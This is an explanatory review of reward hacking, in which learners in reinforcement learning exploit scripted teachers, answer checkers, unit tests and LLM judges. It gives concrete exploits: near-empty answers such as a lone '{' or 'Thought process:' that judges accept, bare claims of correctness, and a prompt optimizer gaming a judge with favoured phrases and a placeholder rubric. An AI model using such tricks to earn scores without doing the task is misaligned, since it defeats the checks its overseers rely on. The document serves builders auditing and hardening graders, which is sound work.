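# When learners exploit automated teachers: scripts, graders, training partners and LLM judges

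## What it means to learn the teacher instead of the task

In reinforcement learning, a computer system called the learner receives an input, responds, and gets a numerical score called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the learner to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the designer's intention affects this process only through the reward. The learner's rule for turning inputs into responses is its policy, though researchers often use that word for the learner itself.

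People can give rewards, but they are slow. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a language model for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, which is more than five million answers. A program scored them. For mathematics problems, the program compared the model's final answer, which had to be in a box, with the correct one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases.

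A programmatic teacher is any automated source of instructions, responses or rewards, such as a script, a simulated user, a suite of tests, a second neural network, or an LLM judge (a large language model instructed to grade). The part of the teacher that only scores answers is called the grader, and a grader that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" is called a verifier. Programmatic teachers have quirks, which are regularities that affect the reward but aren't part of the task. A learner that adapts to these quirks can get high rewards and still be unable to do the task.

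### A teacher that rewards exact matches

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposes an early and unusually explicit design for a programmatic teacher. The machine first learns in a small text-only world, before it meets any people. A scripted Teacher sets tasks in simple English, and a scripted Environment carries out commands such as moving, turning and picking things up. For each task, the Teacher stores a small set of expected responses and rewards the Learner only when its behavior exactly matches one of them. If the Learner asks for help, the Teacher can react only to a fixed list of expressions.

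The paper considered this enough because the Teacher's job was to start general learning, and people would supply the knowledge later. It expected the Learner to leave this "kindergarten" with very poor English but strong learning skills. The proposed tests would therefore count how many new tasks a Learner mastered in a fixed time. These tasks would differ considerably from the old ones and could involve an unfamiliar map, objects with new uses, buying and selling, or even a Teacher that spoke another language. The paper argued that memorizing requires exponentially more resources as tasks get harder, so only a Learner that generalizes could keep up.

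In the first lessons, the Teacher dictates a command and the Learner earns reward by passing it on to the Environment, which it can do by copying the text. The paper acknowledges that reward at this stage is not tied to understanding. Later the Teacher asks the Learner to pick up an unnamed object in front of it, and the Learner can try every object name it has until one works. The paper anticipates this too, and plans to teach a "look" command that would make the search unnecessary. It also warns that a look-up table can appear to have learned a rule when the test overlaps with the training examples.

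Mikolov and colleagues anticipated these shortcuts, but they rely almost entirely on the test to guard against them. During training, the only pressure against a shortcut is that a faster solution leaves more time to earn further reward. This discourages exhaustive search but not look-up tables, which are fast. The argument from exponential cost also holds only if the script varies too much for any table to cover, which depends on whoever writes the script. The Roadmap is a proposal with no trained Learner, so it offers no evidence either way.

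### Task success plus a quirk

A simple equation makes the problem easier to handle. For an input *x* and a response *y*,

reward(*x*, *y*) = task success(*x*, *y*) + quirk(*x*, *y*) + noise.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for LLM judges that grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria. It defines reward hacking as a rise in the average quirk term during training while average task success stays flat or falls.

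A quirk that adds the same amount to every response is harmless, since it gives the learner no reason to prefer one response over another. A quirk leads the learner away from the task only if some responses earn more from it than others, the learner actually produces those responses, and they are not also the better ones. Wang and colleagues could observe this because they planted the quirks themselves. A second judge looked for one chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found that feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight combinations of task and quirk. In six of them, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or dropped. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the quirk, which they suggest was probably because it so rarely produced the feature to begin with.

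On the instruction-following task, hacking of the word quirk set in at step 116, of the formatting quirk at step 301 and of the self-praise quirk at step 478. Over the first 60 steps, the word quirk had been slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and self-praise had been much less common in good ones. The quirks that were initially more associated with good answers took hold first. With so few runs this is only a correlation, but it suggests that early in training both terms may rise together and the reward curve looks healthy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for a goal first helps the goal, until the correlation between them breaks down.

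How far reward can diverge from usefulness depends partly on how often the teacher makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard. If very large errors are vanishingly rare, loosening the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful. If they are more common (a "heavy-tailed" error), some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to be the first, safer kind. A verifier gives at most 1 per answer, which rules out unlimited reward, but a wrong answer that it always accepts gets the same reward as a right one and may be far easier to produce.

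### Simple, deterministic, predictable

The problem with scripted teachers is predictability, the extent to which the learner can anticipate what the teacher will do. People who worry about these teachers tend to call them "too simple" or "too deterministic", but those are different properties. A teacher is simple if its rules are short, and deterministic if the same input always brings the same response.

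Suppose a tutor program names one of ten objects and rewards the learner for fetching it. The task is to understand the name. Now suppose the learner cannot read and can only guess which object comes next.

| How the tutor chooses the object | Short rules? | Deterministic? | Share of rewards without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the ten objects in order | Yes | Yes | All, once the learner has the order |
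| Scrambles the round number with a secret key | Yes | Yes | About one in ten |
| Draws at random, with the pear at 90% | Yes | No | Nine in ten |
| Follows a list of 10,000 individually written requests, 90% of them for the pear | No | Yes | At least nine in ten |

Only predictability indicates how much the illiterate learner can earn, and it depends on the learner as much as on the tutor. If the second tutor restarts from round one every day with the same key, a learner with a good memory can learn the whole sequence and earn every reward, much as an agent can beat a deterministic Atari game by replaying memorized moves.

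Both kinds of mismatch occur in real training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random part of a rubric out of the reward at each training step. A hash, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way, selects the criteria that count from the prompt's identifier and the step number. This rule is short, but a model that sees only the prompt cannot work out the selection. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) audited an LLM judge with about 1.5 billion parameters. The judge is much more complex than a short set of rules, yet it accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer on 63% of mathematics problems.

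### How a wrong answer gets reinforced

Many experiments with programmatic teachers train the learner with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The learner writes several answers to the same prompt, and the teacher scores each one. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal from that prompt weakens.

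Scoring each answer against its group has two consequences for how a learner picks up the teacher's quirks. First, a bonus that every answer in the group receives drops out when the average is subtracted, so the learner learns only from differences within the group. Second, the same reward counts for more in a group where most answers fail. If the teacher accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, whether it is a real solution or just a "{". If the teacher accepts six of the eight, each of the six gets about 0.5. In the early training steps that Lyu and colleagues measured, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

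Accepting the "{" is a false positive because the grader rewards a wrong answer. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers of a given kind that the grader accepts, and one grader can have very different rates for different kinds. The effect of a high rate depends on the learner's propensity, which is how often it tries that kind of answer before training starts. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two and call the product exposure. If a learner writes 256 answers per step, uses some trick in 2% of them and has it accepted 60% of the time, it gets about three false rewards per step. Before training, only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from their model fell into the 14 known families of tricks. Even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given fewer than 0.03 false rewards per step, so a grader can have a serious flaw that the learner never exploits during a whole training run.

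A false negative is the opposite error, a right answer that the grader rejects. Lyu and colleagues checked a rule-based grader by hand on 200 responses and found five disagreements, all correct answers that the model had failed to put in a box. These errors waste good answers and push the learner toward whatever format the grader can read. They are usually a minor problem in mathematics, but they would be a bigger one for the Teacher in the 2015 Roadmap, because exact matching rejects every sensible response that the script's author did not think of.

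That Teacher also shows why counting grading errors is not enough. It requires an exact match, so it almost never rewards a wrong response. But the Learner can earn correct rewards without learning the skill, by copying the right response or by trying names in turn. "Task success" in the equation therefore has to mean success across the situations the designer cares about, and the situations this Teacher produces may be a poor sample of those.

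### Proxy scores and gold scores

Because the training reward contains the quirk, a rising reward does not prove that the learner is improving. Researchers therefore score the same answers again with a better grader that is not used in training. The training grader gives the proxy score, and the better grader gives the gold score. If both graders are LLM judges, they are called the proxy judge and the gold judge. The usual reason for not training on the better grader is its price. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the gold judge cost 20 times as much per word as the proxy judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks.

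In their standard run on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at about 31% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score, given by the training judge, kept climbing to 72%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured the same rise and fall with reward models, which are networks trained to imitate people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, still treat this pattern as the basic fact that a theory of such training has to explain.

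The gold judge is usually another model with its own quirks, and Yang and colleagues say theirs is not ground truth. They therefore put no weight on the size of the gap between the two scores and look only at whether the curves diverge. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount lowers its whole curve, but it cannot make that curve fall while the other rises. A gold judge whose mistakes change with the learner's style could, and they concede that the two curves alone cannot rule this out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the risk by using three strong judges from different companies and counting a criterion as met only when all three agree that it is.

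Even a perfect gold judge would miss the copying Learner, because its answers are correct. Detecting the copying requires a held-out teacher, one that teaches the same task but was not used in the learner's training. Similarly, when two networks train together and settle on a private code, their co-adaptation, in which each adjusts to the other's behavior, shows up only in cross-play, where each works with a partner it did not train with.

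### Modeling the teacher is not the fault

Research on teaching suggests that a good learner attends to its teacher as well as the task. Pedagogical learning is learning on the assumption that the evidence comes from a helpful teacher. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) starts from an earlier experiment in which people taught others the outline of a hidden rectangle by marking points as inside or outside it. The teachers put their points near the corners. Two well-placed corner points are enough to identify a rectangle, but only if the learner assumes they were chosen to help. Learners who saw the same points but believed they were random did worse.

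Ouyang and Frank then asked online workers to teach text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by example. The workers tended to use near misses, for instance 12345 as a match followed by 1234 as a non-match. An ordinary statistical learner picks the pattern that best fits the labels. The pedagogical learner picks the pattern for which a helpful teacher would most likely have chosen those examples. This raised accuracy from 0.25 to 0.8 in the most favorable setting and made no difference in the least favorable. The test was small, with only three candidate patterns per problem, and Ouyang and Frank suspected that mislabeled examples would do more harm to a learner that assumes a helpful teacher than to an ordinary one.

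*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to learners that improve by many small numerical adjustments. At each step, a teacher picks the most useful example from a batch of 20. The learner adjusts to that example as usual, then moves a little further in the direction that distinguishes it from the examples the teacher passed over. This learner beat an otherwise identical one that ignored the teacher's choices on regression, classification and inferring goals from demonstrations. It also did better when people did the teaching. The benefit vanished when the teacher picked examples at random, which the paper attributes to "over-interpretation of the examples", meaning that the learner treated random choices as informative. A teacher that deliberately picked the least useful examples did much less damage, provided the learner knew the teacher was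 doing this. The learner needs an accurate model of the teacher, whether or not the teacher is helpful.

The pedagogical learner and the illiterate learner that memorized the order of the objects both exploit regularities in their teacher. The pedagogical learner uses them to find the rectangle, and can then label new points without the teacher. The illiterate learner has learned only the order, so what it learned is useless when the order changes.

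Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching tends to be a worse error than failing to recognise teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a robot that watches a person walk to learn whether stepping on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while someone who wants to teach always takes the grass. When the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes teaching firmly concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong if the person was only walking. A robot that assumes ordinary walking learns too little from a real teacher, but what it learns is sound. The paper proves that in any task where both sides share the payoff, mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching never turns out better than the reverse mistake. In data from 60 human participants, the robot that assumed no teaching did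 slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. This was apparently because real people teach less consistently than the model of them predicted.

Milli and Dragan show that giving a learner a more accurate model of its teacher can backfire, because a model that predicts the teacher's behavior better can be worse for inferring the goal behind it. Their example has two possible goals and one ambiguous action. The better predictor has the correct frequencies for all the actions and treats the ambiguous one as equally likely under both goals, so a learner using it can't infer anything about the goal from that action. The worse predictor overestimates how often the second goal leads to the ambiguous action, so a learner using it guesses the second goal. That guess is right two times out of three in the example's data.

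## Choosing a teacher: rules, scripts and LLM judges

Builders of programmatic teachers mostly choose between hand-written rules, scripts that act out a whole lesson, and LLM judges. These differ in price, in what they can grade, and often in whether they err by rejecting good answers or accepting bad ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based checker and an LLM verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the LLM verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

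Gupta and Joshi think that whether a grader tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model. One reward model in their review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Matching answers

*DeepSeek-R1* makes the best-known case for rules, arguing that they are hard to exploit, not that they are accurate. Its developers found that neural reward models invite reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. They therefore used only rules for mathematics, code and logic. They had no such rules for general requests, so they used reward models there, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to hacking. They also concede that dependable rules are hard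 to devise for tasks such as writing.

A mathematics checker first extracts the final answer from the learner's text, for example from a box, and normalizes it by removing spaces and unifying notation. It then compares the result with a reference answer by matching the text, by checking that the numbers agree within some tolerance, or by using algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal. A correct answer can fail at any of these steps.

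In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested the checkers by rewriting each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a period, so every rejection was certain to be an error. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they are supposed to handle. Two of the four were different settings of one library, Math-Verify, yet they gave different verdicts on half of the cases. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and difficult mathematics had little to do with them. Learners do not produce these variants at equal rates, so the figures don't measure how many real answers a checker would wrongly reject. But the test needs no GPU, and most of the faults it finds are easy to fix.

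Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the best figures for real answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They collected 8,000 model responses to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label them, after checking that its labels agreed closely with people's. When three rule-based checkers graded responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, about 99% or more of the answers they accepted were right. But they accepted only 78% to 95% of the right answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. One checker rejected "45°" because the reference answer was π/4. Another typical error is rejecting "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

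The checkers also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. Measuring the false-negative rate before training may therefore underestimate the rate for the trained learner.

### When rules accept wrong answers

Rules can also produce false positives, often in a completely regular pattern. One checker that Xin tested allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more. Someone who audited the checker only on small numbers would miss these errors.

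Unit tests, which run a program on prepared inputs, check only the cases someone wrote down. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan in which an automated attacker looked for patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. When an LLM wrote stricter tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct patch. Even a proof checker such as Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

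Other false positives arise because the rule checks only part of what the builder wants. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model makes decisions under a policy written as code and explains each decision. A grader that checks only the decision cannot distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. It ranked the unfaithful one higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. The policy code can also be out of date. With one rule missing, it gave the wrong decision in 10% of 124,416 situations.

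### Scripted teachers

A script sets the tasks, demonstrates or replies, and often gives the reward. In two well-known examples from before modern language models, the script took the place of a person.

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, wanted people to be able to teach an agent to follow instructions in a simple grid world, such as "open the door on your left". Learners at the time needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations for tasks that look trivial, far more than a person would provide. So the researchers wrote a bot to play the teacher while they and others worked on making learners more efficient. The bot has privileged access to the task, because it receives each instruction as a tree of goals instead of a sentence it has to interpret. The researchers argued that this was reasonable because a human teacher would also understand the task already.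 However, they let the bot use only the parts of the grid it has already seen. Otherwise it could walk straight to a hidden object, and the learner couldn't know why.

The bot's demonstrations were correct but not easy to learn from. On one simple level, learners needed between 8,400 and 12,400 of them, but only 1,500 to 2,100 from another agent that had learned the level by reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that this agent had the same network design as the learner. Success on the easiest level is no evidence that the learner understands language, because the level contains a single object and the learner can go to it without reading the instruction. This was deliberate, since the level is meant to teach movement.

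*Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes a scripted teacher that asked questions about short stories or films and commented on the learner's answers. In the main version, the teacher had six templates for saying that an answer was right, and it rewarded only half of the right answers, chosen at random. After a wrong answer, it gave the correct one. The researchers valued a simulator because it made experiments repeatable and easy to analyze, but they insisted that a method also work on real language, so they paid online workers to comment on 10,000 answers. The workers' comments were far more varied than the six templates. One told the learner, "That's a movie genre and not the name of the writer."

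Withholding half of the rewards amounts to a false-negative rate of 50%. On the story questions, a learner that imitated its own rewarded answers reached 74% accuracy after one round of training and 98% after six. When the teacher rewarded every right answer, the figures were 95% and 100%. The missing rewards mostly slowed learning. This is somewhat encouraging for builders who use answer matchers, but the script withheld rewards at random. A matcher that cannot parse degrees rejects "45°" every time, so more training will not teach the learner that the answer was right.

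Few builders would write such a teacher today, since an LLM can play a user with much more varied language. It is still a useful precaution to give the teacher only information that the learner could obtain, as the BabyAI bot illustrates.

### What a judge can grade

Advocates of LLM judges point out that a judge can compare meanings. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule-based checker Math-Verify and a range of judges on VerifyBench, a set of answers with human-checked labels. Math-Verify was right on 67% of the answers, GPT-4o on 94%, and a judge with 3 billion parameters on 88%. The advantage was smaller on a harder version of the test, where Math-Verify scored 76%, GPT-4o scored 84%, and some of the smaller judges scored lower than Math-Verify.

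Many tasks have no reference answer to match. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes LLM judges that grade contract edits and code readability. Wahi writes mostly about how such judges fail, but still calls them the only scalable option for grading meaning.

Judges that grade against a rubric also tend to be too generous. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with their panel of three strong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak judge had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical criteria, and 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on scientific ones. Even a perfect judge would not solve the whole problem, because the rubric may omit something that matters.

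### Near-empty answers

Zhao and colleagues discovered a weakness of LLM judges by accident. One of their training runs collapsed, and the learner began to produce answers of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these answers even though it was given the correct answer for comparison.

They then tried ten near-empty answers on many judges, using five sets of questions. Some answers were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the others were phrases that typically open a solution. The table compares the judges' false-positive rates with their accuracy on VerifyBench.

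| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one question set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

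A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers gives almost no warning that it will accept near-empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two-thirds of the near-empty answers and Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, with every opening sentence labeled as wrong. The ten test answers were not among the added sentences, so the improvement carried over to openings that the model had not seen. But Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fixed answers, not against a learner in training.

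A larger judge is not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate was lowest at half a billion parameters, but that model's verdicts were barely better than chance. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

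Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge compared only the answer with the reference, worked much better. The 72-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to make sense of the answer.

These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

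### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Huang and colleagues compared two designs of model-based verifier. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative verifier gives only the verdict. They took 471 mathematics problems and submitted 13 kinds of junk as answers, including lone symbols, gibberish and sentences asserting that the answer was correct. One small generative model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted 77.9% of the answers in its worst category. A generative model trained specifically to check answers accepted up to 28.5%. The two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify project, accepted at most 1.1% in the six main categories.

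The paper suggests that junk can steer a verifier's written reasoning, so a verifier that writes no reasoning is harder to steer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the table above gave their verdicts without reasoning and many still accepted near-empty answers. The paper also suggests that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones teaches it to ignore superficial features. Since both robust verifiers come from one project, the evidence is stronger for xVerify than for discriminative verifiers in general.

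Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the junk answers on average in this test, compared with 66.8% of the near-empty answers in the earlier one. The prompts probably account for much of the difference. Huang and colleagues' prompt for judges without special training leaves out the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense. Because the error rate depends on both the model and the prompt, a builder who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

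They also trained learners with some of these verifiers. After fine-tuning, one small generative verifier recognized 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But after about 450 training steps, the learner was earning rewards from it with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. With xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the score from GPT-4o. The verifier without fine-tuning also accepted a lot of junk in the fixed test, yet the learner did not exploit it, so the error rate on a fixed test does not show which errors a learner will find.

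### Deciding which verdict is final

Builders can combine rules and judges, but they have to decide which can overrule the other. In the hybrid that Huang and colleagues propose, a rule-based checker grades first, and a model then reviews only the answers it rejected. On one training set, adding the model raised the share of right answers recognized from 93.5% to 96.8%, while the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. A learner trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with rules alone, but its training took about a quarter longer.

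This order doesn't protect against the judge's false positives. A lone "{" fails the rules, goes to the judge, and may earn the reward there. The fine-tuned verifier that the learner exploited was used this way, to check answers that had failed the rules.

Wahi argues for the opposite order, in which no judge can reverse a mechanical rejection. He bases this on experience running systems in which one LLM, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the prompt of another, the agent, and kept the versions that scored best. In one case the optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with stock phrases full of terms that the judge favored. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

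In a separate incident, Wahi adjusted the instructions for a code-quality judge on 15 code directories until 80% of its scores exactly matched human scores. On the full set of 54 directories, only 51.9% matched. This looks like overfitting to the small set, but the labels also differed. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labeled the rest.

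The same judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because it had a memory leak that would eventually crash it. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of only five directories.

Wahi's mechanical checks limit how much the optimizer may change at once, look for instructions to read files, and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the right format. Wahi also hides some cases from the optimizer and includes an impossible case that an agent can pass only by cheating. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Wahi didn't run a comparison without them, so it isn't clear how much they improved the final systems. For free-form tasks, the decision to keep a change still depends on a pass rate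 determined by an LLM judge.

Mechanical parts can fail too. In an early version, the optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's output became unreadable. The program that read the scores filled in a 3 for each missing score. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder.

The two orders suit different kinds of rule. Failing to match the reference is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so it makes sense to let a judge review the answer. An empty answer or a program that doesn't run is certainly wrong, so no judge should be able to accept it. A builder could therefore reject such answers first, then match the rest against the reference, and send only the mismatches to a judge. Neither paper tested this combination.

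| Kind of teacher | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Cost | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matcher | Number within too wide a tolerance; right answer with bad reasoning | Right answer in an unusual form or unit | Very low; runs without a GPU | Mathematics and other tasks with short, definite answers |
| Unit tests | Program that fails only on untested inputs | Correct program that a faulty test rejects | Low to run, but good tests take work to write | Programming |
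| Scripted tutor | Success by copying or guessing, without understanding | Sensible response that the script does not provide for | Low to run, but each task needs its own script | Small artificial worlds and controlled experiments |
| Generative LLM judge | Near-empty answer, confident assertion or favored vocabulary | Valid reasoning that differs from the reference explanation | One model call per answer, longer with reasoning | Open-ended work that rules cannot grade |
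| Discriminative verifier | Few known so far; junk accepted about 1% of the time or less | Right answer that needs several steps to recognize as equivalent | One short model call, plus the cost of training the verifier | Definite answers in varied forms |
| Rules, then a judge for rejected answers | Whatever the judge wrongly accepts | Right answer that both reject | About a quarter more training time in one experiment | Mathematics and science where rules miss many right answers |

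## Finding and patching a grader's errors before training

A grader can have far more errors than its builder has time to fix. An audit before training ranks them by exposure, which is how likely the learner is to give a particular wrong answer multiplied by how often the grader marks that answer correct. The builder can then fix the most dangerous errors first.

### The audit step by step

Lyu and colleagues used the following procedure to predict which flaw in an LLM judge a learner would exploit first.

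1. List the suspect answers. They took 13 kinds of junk from Huang and colleagues' test and added the solution openers that Zhao and colleagues had found. Choose an exact string for each kind, because a single string's false-positive rate can differ from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points.
2. Submit each string to the grader as the answer to several hundred problems and record the share it accepts. Use the same prompt, answer extraction and sampling settings as in training.
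3. Sample the untrained learner on the training problems and count how often it produces each kind of answer. They drew 16 answers to each of 250 problems, about 5% of what the learner writes in one training run.
4. Multiply the two rates by the number of answers per training step.
5. Rank the products and start at the top.

Suppose a learner writes 256 answers per step. In 4% of them, it asserts that the answer is correct without solving the problem. In another 0.5%, it writes only "{".

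| Wrong answer | Propensity | False-positive rate | False rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 4% | 30% | 256 × 0.04 × 0.30 ≈ 3.1 |
| Lone "{" | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2 |

The learner would collect more than twice as many rewards from bare assertions as from the "{", but someone who examined only the judge would fix the "{" first because the judge accepts it three times as often. In the main experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no answer with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, and only the bare assertion is above that level. They also fitted a formula for the step *t* at which exploitation begins, given the exposure *x*: ln *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 ln *x*. Doubling the exposure roughly halves *t*, and at an exposure of 3.1 exploitation begins at about step 90.

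The "{" could still become a problem later in training, because exposure describes the untrained learner and so predicts only the first exploit. Lyu and colleagues set up four more runs with a similar pair of exploits, where the learner wrote one kind of junk more often but the judge accepted the other kind more often. In three of these runs, the kind that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first exploit, although its exposure had started at only 0.89 to 1.46. Once an exploit fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, and only an answer that the judge accepts even more often can become more common.

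### Thirty-six runs against seven judges

The evidence for exposure comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lyu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. The untrained model almost never wrote junk, so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with 14 kinds of junk. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model so that every kind had each share once. How often the learner wrote a kind of junk therefore did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it, so they could separate the two factors.

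Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three versions of the model, and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more used three other judges on the hard problems, and the last three were controls that used a model fine-tuned without junk. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the learner on 100 separate problems. They counted a kind of junk as exploited when its share of accepted wrong answers stayed at least five percentage points above its starting value for two tests in a row.

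Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first kind of junk to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That kind had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs it had neither. The three judges that were not used to set the 1.92 level provided a fairer test of it, and the level correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of their nine runs.

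Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate on a broader measure. Given a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited kind of junk from the 24 core runs, exposure ranks the exploited kind higher about 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone does so about 94% of the time. Ranking by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does so only 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The false-positive rate is therefore a good guide to which answers are dangerous, and propensity mainly helps predict which one the learner will exploit first.

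In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues used only two kinds of junk at a time, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted one kind and either the false-positive rate or the propensity predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training. Exposure gave the correct prediction all six times. Exploitation also began within the predicted range of steps each time, but always in the first half of it.

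These experiments help explain an odd result from Huang and colleagues, whose learner exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate original model. Lyu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97.9% for the fine-tuned verifier and 93.3% for the original on the learner's ordinary answers, which contain almost no junk. But the fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, the learner exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one, the only run in which the original's highest exposure passed 1.92. Fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference, because only the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question.

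A newer judge is not necessarily safer. Lyu and colleagues audited two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

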